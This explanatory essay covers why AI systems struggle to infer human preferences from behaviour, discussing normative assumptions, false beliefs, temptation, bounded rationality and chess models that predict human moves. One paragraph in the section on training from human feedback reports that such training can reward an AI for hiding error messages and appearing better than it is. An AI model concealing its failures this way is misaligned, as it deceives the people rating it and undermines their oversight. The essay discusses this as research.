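An observer needs far more of this extra information to infer what real people want. Mindermann and Armstrong use the example of anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A complete table of one person's behaviour would list the price she would pay for chocolate in each case, but it wouldn't show how much of that price came from the digits and how much from her liking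 for chocolate. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so an observer has to get the rest from somewhere else.

A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program. If the true pair were 50 bits longer than the indifferent one, an observer would initially consider it about a quadrillion times less likely. Further observation would not change that ratio, because both pairs predict the behaviour perfectly.

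The first three steps are well supported, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one, where operations like reversing a sign take little code. The fourth step is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it by noting that nobody has found a simple rule for identifying irrational behaviour, and that people's judgements of it vary. In one study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The same NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted version assumed this step, but found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

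Other measures of simplicity don't seem to do better. Mindermann and Armstrong also tried counting a program's running time, and the indifferent pair still counted as simple. So did the other two, if the planner can read the code of the reward function. In a note on Armstrong's post, Rohin Shah says the proof doesn't clearly carry over to regularisation, the range of techniques engineers use in practical machine learning to favour simpler models, but he suggests that these would probably fail too.

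### Does the argument prove too much?

Physicists also split what they observe into two parts, the laws of nature and the starting conditions. They could fit every observation with empty starting conditions and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet nobody concludes from this that physics is impossible. If the argument about preferences works equally well against physics, the argument must be flawed.

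One difference is that physicists mostly want predictions, and any accurate split between laws and conditions will give them those. Sometimes they need the right split, for example to say what would have happened under different conditions, but then they can run an experiment that changes the conditions while the laws stay the same. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment on Victor, because it would mean giving him a different reward function while keeping his planner the same.

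Researchers can get close to this by setting people tasks with a known goal. An observer that learns how people err in these tasks might apply the same pattern elsewhere. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes one study that estimated drivers' skill, but the researchers had to supply the fact that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. *Supervised Reward Inference* accepts the 2018 result and concludes that methods which use only behaviour must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

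A better objection is to the fourth step. Suppose the shortest program for Victor's behaviour contains his wants as one part and his planning as another. Each pair in the table includes a program for his behaviour, so each would contain the true pair and be a few lines longer than it. A preference for simplicity would then favour the true pair. The first three steps don't rule this out, so the argument has a gap.

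But even then, the reversed pair would be only a few bits longer than the true pair, and a difference that small could depend on the choice of programming language. Brains also probably don't divide so neatly. Christiano describes human decisions as the product of a messy collection of interacting processes. If he is right, the shortest program for Victor's behaviour will have many parts, and someone will still have to decide which of them to call his wants.

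### Evidence from brains, evolution and other people

So far the observer has looked only at behaviour. A superhuman AI could also study Victor's brain, the evolutionary history that produced it, and what other people say about him. A pair that fits his behaviour might look much less plausible once it has to fit this evidence too.

In an example from Mindermann and Armstrong, seeing how a person reached a decision does help to show what she wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting as though he holds them. She calls. She may want money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. The call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites. But if an observer could see that she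 decided by calculating the odds, it could conclude that she wanted the money, whereas if she relied on Bob's manner, it could conclude that she wanted him to win.

This works because the example gives Alice's reasoning as a short program in which labels such as "board" show what each quantity stands for. Neurons have no such labels, so an observer of a real brain would first have to decide which activity represents the cards, which represents Bob, and which counts as wanting something. Brain evidence could still narrow the possible explanations considerably. If the observer insists that a planner must correspond to something the brain does, it can probably dismiss the idea that Victor carefully works out the best action and then does the opposite. But this requirement is an extra assumption that doesn't come from his behaviour.

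Evolution explains why people have brains that pursue goals, but it is a poor guide to what people want. Christiano thinks that any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success. People want many things that do nothing for their reproduction, so an AI that used this answer would misjudge them badly.

Other people's opinions would help if the AI could trust them. When Victor's wife says that he really does care about cancer, her remark is one more piece of behaviour, and it fits both explanations of him because she could be saying it out of loyalty. The AI needs a reason to treat her remark as evidence of what he wants, and a record of what people say doesn't contain one.

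### Normative assumptions

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. If a man is red in the face, shouting and throwing punches, almost everyone will conclude that he is angry and wants to hurt somebody. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people must be relying on more than observation and a bias towards simple explanations. They also use premises about which wants are likely and what counts as acting sensibly, which Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*. These premises can't be derived from behaviour alone.

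Some critics object that "what Victor wants" means roughly what people would conclude through their ordinary practice of explaining one another. Similarly, someone who simulated a computer atom by atom would find no files in the physics, but the computer would still have files, because files are what the file viewer shows. On this view, the theorem proves only that an observer who ignores this practice of explanation can't recover what it describes.

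This is a good account of what the word "want" means, but an AI would still have to learn the practice from somewhere. Both sides therefore agree that the AI needs more than behaviour, but they disagree about how far the practice can be trusted. Suppose programmers train a system to detect clickbait, using headlines they have labelled themselves. A clickbait label records their judgement that people would click on the headline but wouldn't really want to read the article. The system may do well on similar headlines, because people's judgements about these mostly agree. But a powerful AI could put people in situations unlike any they have experienced, where they may have conflicting intuitions about each other, or none.

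The theorem doesn't establish how much an AI would have to assume, and it may be fairly little. An AI could exclude the three pairs in the table by assuming only that people want something, do better than chance at getting it, and sometimes make mistakes. Excluding other bad explanations would take further assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong see a large unexplored space between assuming noisy rationality and assuming nothing but simplicity. Researchers have since tried learning the planner from data under weak assumptions, and language models may have learned many of people's normative assumptions from text.

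In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) worked out what an observer can infer about a person's preferences under some modest assumptions. The person is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. She knows how much she enjoyed each film, but the observer sees only which films she chose.

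Suppose the observer assumes only that she learns, meaning that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. It can then find her favourite by guessing that she likes best whatever she chose last, and its total loss will be at most slightly greater than hers. But no method can reliably learn how strongly she prefers thrillers. A viewer who likes them a little more than comedies and one who likes them far more could both end up watching nothing else.

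To learn how strong her preference is, the observer needs to assume more. If she chooses with Boltzmann noise, her estimates of how much she likes each option become accurate over time, and the observer knows β, then the observer can work out the differences between her rewards from how often she picks each option. To infer the value of each reward, it must also assume what the rewards add up to. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved guarantees for this case and left some related cases open.

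Even the weaker assumption fails for cancer research. A viewer can sample every kind of film in a few months, but chemists may never try the right compound, so their shortfall may not shrink. An AI that assumed they were learning in this sense would repeat the original mistake.

A better assumption here is that people usually choose what they want when they have few options and understand where each one leads. An AI that predicts people accurately can tell that nearly all patients would take a proven cure if a doctor offered it and explained it. With this assumption, the AI can conclude that people want a cure, and their failure to find one is no longer evidence that they don't.

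The same assumption doesn't settle what Victor wants. Suppose the AI predicts that he would give to the best laboratory in private, but to the most glamorous gala if his friends were watching. He understands his options equally well in both cases. To decide which choice shows what he wants, the AI would need a further assumption about whether an audience distorts people's preferences or is part of what they care about.

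## Mistakes from false beliefs and weak resolve

An AI can't learn from behaviour alone which human actions are mistakes, so somebody has to supply that knowledge. The most direct way is to write particular kinds of mistake into the error model. Two familiar kinds are acting on a false belief about what an action will lead to, and giving in to temptation, where a person does something she had planned not to do even though she knows what it will lead to.

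### The doctor and the allergic patient

Critch and Krueger describe a doctor, Alice, who prescribes penicillin for her patient Charlie's ear infection. Her intern, Bob, knows that Charlie has had severe allergic reactions to penicillin. If Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs are correct, he has to conclude either that Charlie has got over his allergy or that Alice wants to hurt him. The more sensible explanation is that she doesn't know about the allergy.

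To reach it, Bob has to consider what Alice believes as well as what she wants. In the formula for noisy rationality, he replaces the value that he would put on an action with the value that Alice would expect from it, given her own beliefs. He then infers both together. With b for her beliefs, and assuming that what she wants and what she believes are independent to begin with:

P(R, b | action) ∝ P(action | R, b) × P(R) × P(b)

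Suppose Bob is certain that Charlie is still allergic. He thinks that one doctor in a thousand would want to harm a patient, and that there is a 5% chance Alice missed the allergy. She would choose penicillin half the time if she expected it to do what she wanted, and once in a thousand times if she expected the opposite. (All these figures are invented.)

| What Alice wants | Does she know about the allergy? | Probability before | Chance she prescribes penicillin | Probability after |
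|---|---|---|---|---|
| To help | No | 5.0% | 50% | 94.6% |
| To help | Yes | 94.9% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| To harm | Yes | 0.095% | 50% | 1.8% |
| To harm | No | 0.005% | 0.1% | nearly 0% |

Bob's confidence that Alice wants to help falls only from 99.9% to 98.2%. If he had assumed she knew about the allergy, his confidence would have fallen to 67%.

But the prescription doesn't help distinguish a kind doctor who missed the allergy from a malicious one who knew about it. Both would prescribe penicillin half the time, so the odds between them stay at about 53 to 1. Bob trusts Alice because of what he already believed about doctors. An AI that had no idea what doctors want, and gave all four rows the same probability, would end up split almost evenly between the two explanations.

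More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help the AI, just as watching the man with the two buttons for longer wouldn't show which one he wanted to press. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that when two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that relies only on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

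Bob needs evidence that distinguishes the two explanations. He can get it most easily by mentioning the allergy to Alice, which changes what she knows without changing what she wants. If she wants to help Charlie, she will almost certainly switch to another drug. A malicious doctor might also switch, now that somebody is watching, so Bob would learn more if Alice insisted on penicillin than if she switched.

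An observer can sometimes learn what a person believes by waiting to see what she does next. *MMToM-QA* (2024), a set of test questions about people looking for things, includes such cases. Someone who walks past a cupboard without opening it may be leaving it until later. But if she searches everywhere else in vain and still doesn't go back to it, she probably doesn't believe that what she wants is inside.

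### Failed drug trials as evidence

The same change to the formula fixes much of the cancer inference. An AI that knows a certain compound cures cancer values making it at 10 points. If chemists would have given it a one-in-a-million chance of working, making it was worth a hundred-thousandth of a point to them. People who care about cancer would then pass it up about as often as people who don't, so the AI remains 99% sure that people care.

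The AI can also learn from their attempts again. Suppose people lose half a point by running a drug trial, and they give it a 20% chance of producing a cure, which is worth 10 points to them if they care about cancer. If they do care, the trial is worth 1.5 points to them, and with β at 1 they will run it 82% of the time. If they are indifferent, it is worth −0.5 points, and they will run it 38% of the time. Each trial they run therefore roughly doubles the odds that they care, whether or not it succeeds. After ten trials, an AI that started from even odds would be more than 99.9% sure that they care, even if it had known all along that every trial would fail.

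The AI now has to work out what people believe, and with enough freedom to invent beliefs, it can explain any behaviour. For example, it could explain why people build cancer hospitals by supposing that they want others to get cancer and believe that hospitals spread it. To rule this out, the AI needs evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from the choices it is trying to explain, such as what medical schools teach or which papers a chemist had read.

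The mathematics can take such evidence into account. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the full calculation for a sequence of actions. At each step, one term gives the probability of the action given what the person wants and believes, and another gives the probability of her new belief given the state of the world. An observer that knows what she has seen can therefore narrow down what she believes. The paper's model then assumes that people know their surroundings perfectly, which lets an observer learn facts from what they do. Under that assumption, Bob would come to think that Charlie had got over his allergy.

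### Temptation

False beliefs can't explain why someone smokes every day while wishing to quit, because she knows what cigarettes do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses her as an example of someone whose behaviour a model could predict well without identifying what she values.

They model this kind of weakness with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In a simple version, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers 100 dollars now to 110 dollars tomorrow, because the 110 dollars are worth only 55 to her today. But she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because today these are worth about 3.4 and 3.2 dollars to her. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind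 and takes the 100 dollars.

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes *exponential discounting*, in which each day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Someone who discounts this way may be very impatient, but the passing of time never reverses her preferences. Exponential discounting is the only kind with this property, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

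They illustrate the alternative with a gym. Joining is worth −1 point, exercising is worth −16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. Before joining, a hyperbolic discounter values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, the exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and she goes home instead.

She joined because she expected to exercise. Someone who doesn't foresee her own change of mind is a *naive* discounter. A *sophisticated* discounter feels the same temptations but predicts them correctly, so she wouldn't pay for a membership she knew she would never use. In the formal model, the naive person plans as though her future self will measure delays from today, while the sophisticated person knows that her future self will measure them from the moment she chooses.

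### Two routes past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues tested whether an observer could use these ideas to work out what somebody likes. Their setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. A naive diner who prefers the café sets off along the shortest route, which passes a donut shop. When she gets close, the donut becomes too tempting and she goes in. A sophisticated diner with similar preferences walks to the café by a longer route that avoids the shop.

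Each restaurant gives the diner one reward when she arrives and another a step later. So a donut can be very attractive when she is at the door but worth less overall than a vegetarian meal.

The model describes a diner by five things: how much she likes each restaurant; what she believes about them, such as which are open; how steeply she discounts; whether she is naive, sophisticated or free of the problem; and how noisy her choices are. The last corresponds to β. The model starts with a uniform prior over each, calculates how likely each combination is to produce the observed walk, and updates as the observer of Ana's driving did.

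If a diner sets off for the café and ends up eating donuts, the model infers that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donut shop, since otherwise she wouldn't have headed for it. But she can't like it much more, or she would have kept walking.

To see whether ordinary people reason like this, Evans and colleagues first showed 120 people one of the two walks. Participants knew the diner had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips suggesting she preferred the café. They then rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. Those who saw her stop for a donut rated temptation highest, ahead of a wish for variety, a liking for donuts and the café being too far away. Those who saw the long route favoured the explanation that she was avoiding temptation.

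In a second experiment, 31 people saw a version of the walk to the donut shop and 40 saw a version of the long route, in which the noodle shop was closed. They saw no earlier trips, and the diner might be misinformed. Participants wrote their own explanations, and many now suggested something other than temptation, such as that she didn't know about a nearer donut shop, or that she had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model's three leading explanations for each walk were the same as the participants', and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation explains these walks only if the diner's liking for the two kinds of food is within a narrow range, so without other evidence it is the less likely explanation.

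The last experiment compared the method with simply counting choices. Fifty people saw the same diner on three occasions. She ate donuts on two, and on the other she took the long route to the café. Counting therefore favours donuts, as does a model without temptation, which has to treat the trip to the café as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought she did.

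The long route suggests that the diner prefers the café but doesn't trust herself to resist donuts, since someone who liked donuts best would have no reason to walk further to avoid them. She might still give in on other days. The model's confidence rose above 59% when it started with a lower probability that the diner's choices were very noisy.

These are weak majorities, though. In a group of 50, 54% is 27 people. Evans and colleagues report a margin of error of 7 points either way, so an even split is within it. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95% margin would be nearly 14 points. The experiment can't establish that most people would side with the café, but it suggests that about half of the participants didn't judge by the count, which is a problem for any method that relies on it.

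The experiments also measure success by agreement with human judges, since an imaginary diner has no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard. People may be good at explaining why someone walked to a particular restaurant, but an AI would sometimes have to interpret behaviour that human judges don't understand.

### Which self to believe

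The model recovers a preference for the café partly because it defines what the diner wants as her total undiscounted reward and treats discounting as a source of mistakes in her planning. This is a normative assumption, though most people who have given in to temptation and regretted it will find it reasonable. Skalse and Abate point out that "best" no longer has a single meaning for someone whose preferences change over time. Before paying, the woman with the gym membership wanted to exercise, but afterwards she wanted to go home, and the discounting formula doesn't determine which she should do.

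Even if we judge what is best for her by the undiscounted total, her behaviour may not reveal it. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generally does not reveal this when a person discounts non-exponentially.

A simplified version of the gym example, without noise, shows how this can happen. A sophisticated discounter never joins, because she knows she would go home after paying. She would do the same if the benefits of exercise were worth 15 points instead of 30. Without discounting, though, joining and exercising would gain her 13 points if the benefits are worth 30 and lose her 2 if they are worth 15. A helpful assistant should find her a training partner if the benefits are worth 30 points and leave her alone if they are worth 15, but it can't tell which is true from seeing that she doesn't go to the gym.

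### False beliefs in training feedback

False beliefs also cause problems for developers who train AI on human judgements, a method known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). When someone compares two plans for a robot, she judges them by where she thinks they lead. If the training method assumes she knows where they really lead, it will treat her errors as preferences.

Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University. The participants helped a cartoon elf plan a path across a grid to a cookie without falling into any holes. The best path runs right beside the holes when the ground is firm, but the long way round is better when it is slippery, because an elf on a tile next to a hole then has a one-in-three chance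 of sliding towards it.

The goal was the same for everyone. Some participants saw grassy maps and others saw icy ones. Shaheen and colleagues then told a random half that the ground was stable and the rest that it was dangerously slippery, and asked how likely the elf was to slip on a path beside the edge. Next, the participants gave feedback by choosing between two paths, dragging a path into a better shape, and placing obstacles to stop the elf and make it replan. They never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't find out whether the ground was slippery.

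The table gives the differences, in standard deviations, between people who read the safe instruction and people who read the warning. The feedback score measures how close people's favoured paths came to the best paths for slippery ground.

| Effect of the instruction | Grassy maps | Icy maps |
|---|---|---|
| On how risky the edge seemed | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| On feedback, through perceived risk (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) |
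| On feedback, by any other route | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The instructions changed people's feedback even though the goal stayed the same. Shaheen and colleagues found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so a developer probably can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

It is less certain how much of the effect came from beliefs. On the icy maps, the measured change in perceived risk accounted for only about a third of it. The rest may also reflect beliefs, since a single rating is a crude measure of them. Some participants may also have done what they thought the experimenters wanted, though Shaheen and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the ground without telling anybody which path to choose. The two instructions were also about as different as they could be, and most real misunderstandings are subtler.

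Letting people watch the system at work might not correct their false beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks a short cut is dangerous will stop the robot before it gets there, and so never learn that it was safe. The robot may then infer that she prefers the longer route. Shaheen and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang, who found that a learner that ignores false beliefs can infer the opposite of a person's true preferences.

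People can also be wrong about the AI itself. A passenger may want a self-driving car to slip through a narrow gap in traffic if she thinks it can do so safely, and hate the idea if she thinks it can't. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which people's preferences depend on what they believe the AI can do. They prove a limit on how much worse the trained system can turn out, and that limit depends on how far people's beliefs are from an ideal set.

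In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues found that such beliefs affect people's preferences and that simple interventions can change the beliefs. In separate simulations, they found that it is often a mistake for people giving feedback to assume the AI will act perfectly.

This matters more as the gap in ability between the AI and people grows. Suppose an AI proposes two research projects and a cancer specialist has to choose between them. She rejects the stranger one because she doesn't believe the AI could make it work. If the AI knows it could and assumes she knows this too, her rejection looks like evidence that she doesn't much want a cure.

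False beliefs can also give an AI an incentive to hide its failures. If a person sees only part of what a system did, a system that hides an error message may earn the same rating as one that made no error. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a blog post about a theoretical paper on this kind of feedback, describes how training can reward an AI for looking better than it is. The paper also proposes improving the training by modelling what people believe when they give ratings, though this method is still theoretical.

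### Someone has to write the list

Every method in this section requires somebody to have thought of the mistake beforehand. The model of the diner can combine its five ingredients in any way, but it can't add a sixth. If she has forgotten that the café exists, or always picks the first restaurant on a list, the model will attribute her behaviour to whichever of the five fits best, which could be a preference for donuts.

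Many things can come between what people want and what they do. Critch and Krueger mention planning, attention, memory, language and motor control. In one of their examples, the head of a law firm gets a long email from a company she has long wanted as a client. She misses the last line, which asks whether she would take the company on, and replies only with thanks for the update. Her assistant realises that she didn't read to the end, but an AI with no model of attention might think she had turned the company down.

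A programmer has to describe each added failing mathematically and estimate how common it is. Evans and colleagues made this easier by writing the diner's decision process as a short program, which others can extend with new biases. But somebody still has to notice each bias first, and the grid of restaurants is far simpler than most situations where people make mistakes.

Adding false beliefs to the list doesn't even cover everything chemists don't know. The diners in the model may start with wrong information, but they reason perfectly from whatever they believe. Suppose a chemist has read and believes two papers, both correct, that together imply a cure, but she hasn't made the connection. In the model, she would see the implication at once, so an AI that used it would expect her to start making the compound. When she didn't, the AI would again begin to doubt that she wanted a cure.

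## Mistakes from limited thinking

The chemist who has read both papers without connecting them believes nothing false about either one, but probability theory doesn't allow for her failure to connect them. If two claims together imply a third, anyone certain of both must be certain of the third, and anyone who gives each a probability of 90% must give the third at least 80%. In a model that describes her beliefs with probabilities, the only possible explanation for her inaction is therefore that she hasn't read one of the papers or doesn't believe it.

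The rules of chess and the position on the board determine which moves are best, and both players know the rules and can see the whole board. A perfect reasoner who knew the rules would never blunder. People blunder because working out the consequences of a move can take more time, memory and calculation than they have. *Bounded rationality* means choosing sensibly under limits like these. An AI needs a model of it to recognise that people can want a cure for cancer even though they haven't found one.

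### Repairing the cancer calculation

In the original calculation, people weighed up every option that was physically open to them. Suppose instead that they can choose an option only if they think of it, and let c be their chance of thinking of the path to a cure. If they don't think of it, they carry on as they were, regardless of what they want. If they do, they choose by the same formula, with β at 1 and 10 points at stake for people who care.

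P(carry on | they care) = (1 − c) + c × 0.000045

P(carry on | they are indifferent) = (1 − c) + c × 0.5

With c at one in a million, these come to 0.9999990 and 0.9999995. An AI that started out 99% sure that people care would lower its belief by about half a millionth of a percentage point. The correction works even when c is much larger:

| Chance that people think of the path | AI's belief that people care, after they carry on |
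|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 66% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 98.5% |
| One in a million | 99% |

It also removes the effect of high stakes. Under the old assumption, a cure worth 30 points outweighed a million alternatives. Here, raising the stakes from 10 points to 30 leaves the lower four rows almost unchanged, because an option's value can influence only people who have thought of it.

But c has to describe humanity as a whole. Suppose the AI assumed that each of a million chemists had an independent one-in-a-million chance of thinking of the path each year, and that any one of them could produce the cure alone. It would then expect somebody to think of the path in about 63% of years, and after ten years without a cure, it would put the probability that people care at only 40%. But real chemists learn from the same textbooks and use similar instruments, so what one overlooks, the others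 probably overlook too.

The repair keeps the AI from learning something false, but an AI that started at even odds on whether people care would stay there. It has to learn what people want from choices within their reach, such as paying for research, seeking treatment or joining a drug trial. If each of these is worth 3 points to people who care, they will choose it 95% of the time with β at 1, while indifferent people will choose it half the time. Seeing three such choices would raise the AI's probability that people care from 50% to about 87%, and seeing ten would raise it to 99.8%.

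Choices that people can think through can also show how much they care about different outcomes. Suppose a doctor orders a biopsy whenever she thinks the chance of cancer is above 5%. At that threshold, she considers a 5% chance of missing a cancer as bad as a 95% chance of an unnecessary biopsy, so she must consider a missed cancer 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) analysed such yes-or-no decisions in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They found that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that an observer can sometimes identify them exactly even if the person decides imperfectly.

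### Planning a few steps at a time

The figure of one in a million was only an assumption. To estimate how likely people are to find an answer, an observer needs a model of how they look for one. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built such a model for simple games. In one of them, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some of the gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent plans as follows:

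1. It draws a random search budget, which limits how many future positions it will examine.
2. It searches towards its goal, mostly from the positions that look closest to it, until the budget runs out.
3. It follows its unfinished plan to a promising position.
4. It plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

The observer keeps a pool of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the agent moves, the observer extends any plan that has run out, gives more weight to guesses that predicted the move, and drops those that have predicted poorly. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight on guesses with that goal.

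In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings it closer. It should have collected two other keys first, and now it can never reach the gem. The observer still concludes that it wanted the blue gem, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead would make this mistake. Some earlier methods assumed that a goal is always achievable, so they couldn't infer the goal after an irreversible failure.

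Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the observer with eight people who watched ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed. Its judgements correlated at 0.89 with theirs, compared with 0.51 for a model with noisy rationality. On one path, the agent headed for a key, which suggested that it wanted the yellow gem, then turned back for a different key that it needed to get the blue gem. People then judged that it wanted the blue gem, but the noisy model still rated yellow as more likely because it treats undoing a move as a fairly likely mistake.

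Eight people is a very small sample, and the accuracy results also need careful interpretation. Three-quarters of the way through the maze, the new method picked the right gem 74% of the time, while the noisy model did so 33% of the time, the same as guessing. But the noisy model failed mainly because it couldn't finish its calculations. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it in advance the positions the agent would visit, it scored 80%. A very capable AI might finish such calculations without that help, so the comparison with human judges is better evidence than the accuracy results that the new model describes planning more realistically.

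The agents in that test were also simulated, and they either followed the best possible plan or planned exactly as the observer assumed. With paths from five real people, the method still found the right goal 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a game of spelling words with blocks. But its accuracy in the block game fell from 87% to 43% when simulated agents judged their distance from the goal more crudely than the observer assumed. Part of that drop may have occurred because the agents behaved more randomly, which made their behaviour harder for anyone to interpret.

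### Thinking budgets

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives an example of what noisy rationality leaves out. An agent in a maze prefers an orange star to a blue one. When the route to the orange star is easy to find, the agent goes there. In another maze, the route is just as long but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue star. The Boltzmann formula has to give the same probabilities in both mazes, because the routes are worth the same.

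The method assumes that people plan with a procedure that can stop at any time and gives better answers the longer it runs. For each candidate reward function, the observer runs the procedure and records what the person would do if she stopped after each step. It then looks for the combination of rewards and stopping points that best predicts her behaviour. One run of 20 steps includes all the shorter ones, so the observer doesn't need to compute them separately.

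Jacob and colleagues first tested this on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in a maze whose five exits had different values. The method predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for noisy rationality and 16% for a model in which every agent looks 20 moves ahead. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly. Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came from getting the rewards wrong, which is a problem if the aim is to learn what the agents want.

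The advantage nearly disappeared with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three, the method was right 84.0% of the time when it grouped players by skill, compared with 83.9% for a Boltzmann version. When it grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the Boltzmann version. In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival model that adjusted how far players trust calculation over instinct.

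The inferred budgets are more interesting than these scores. In chess, they rose with the player's rating and with the time allowed for the game, as one would expect if they measured thinking. So two models can predict people's choices about equally well even though only one directly estimates how far ahead people looked. An observer needs that estimate to tell inability from indifference. In the chess test, though, the observer didn't have to infer what the players wanted, because Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone was trying to win.

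### Forgetful agents

People may also fail because they have forgotten something they once knew. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, studied this with simulated agents in a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the agent earns a reward by going to the arm of the T that has the same object. At every step, each of its memories of the object has a fixed chance of disappearing. The agent plans as well as it can with what is left, and its behaviour depends on how forgetful it is:

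| Chance of losing a memory at each step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0% | Looks once and goes straight to the right arm |
| 40% | Stays to look several times before leaving |
| 70% | Forgets on the way and goes back to check |
| 100% | Skips the room and turns at random |

An observer can infer an agent's forgetting rate from its moves. The observer starts with equal probabilities for 11 rates, simulates what an agent with each rate might still remember, and favours the rates that best predict the agent's moves. Rates of 40% and 60% can be hard to tell apart for a while, but the error in the estimated rate fell by 90% within 45 steps, and after 100 steps the estimate was off by less than one percentage point on average.

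Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to use these estimates. It rarely interrupted agents with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. All the agents were simulated, and the observer knew from the start how the maze worked and that every agent wanted the reward. The results show that an observer can infer a memory limit from behaviour when it already knows the goal, but they don't show that it could infer the limit and the goal together.

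### People who are still learning

A person's abilities can also change while the observer watches. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that this can make her preferences easier to infer. Suppose she can press one of two buttons, and each gives her an apple or a banana at random. If she knows that the buttons make no difference, the observer can't learn which fruit she likes from her choice. But if she is still working out what the buttons do, she will tend to press the same one again after getting the fruit she wanted and switch after getting the other fruit.

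However, the observer has to know that the person is learning. In a small grid world, Giles and Chan's observer began by giving each of 25 possible reward functions a probability of 4%. When it treated a learner as someone whose behaviour never changes, the probability of the true reward function was barely above 4% after 181 attempts. When it knew that the agent was learning but was wrong about a detail of how the agent learned, that probability often reached 20% or more. The observer's mistakes about learners were worst in the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people get used to a task before recording them.

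Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a guarantee for noisily rational learners, but it applies only once the person has tried every option. It therefore doesn't cover a compound that nobody has made, and cancer researchers can't practise finding a cure before the AI starts watching. The guarantee also gets weaker as the person's rarest choice gets rarer. If she picks some option one time in a million, the bound on the observer's error is at least a million times looser than it would be for an option she always picked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option, so they leave realistic limits on thinking to future work.

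### How chess programs predict weaker players

Chess is a real case in which machines reason better than people and have to interpret what people do. The best engines are far stronger than any human, but *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) points out that engines often play very differently from people. An engine that expected everyone to find its own best move would therefore predict human moves poorly.

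McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, made predicting people a goal in its own right. Their program, Maia, learned from games on the chess website Lichess to predict the move a person would play, including mistakes. It consisted of nine models for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Its successor, *Maia-2* (2024), uses one model for all levels, with the players' ratings as an input.

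Monroe and colleagues tested the latest version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games, leaving out the openings and moves made with very little time left. It predicted 57.1% of the moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, 51.6% for the original and 55.9% for the best earlier competing program. No program could predict every move from the position and the ratings, since two players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position.

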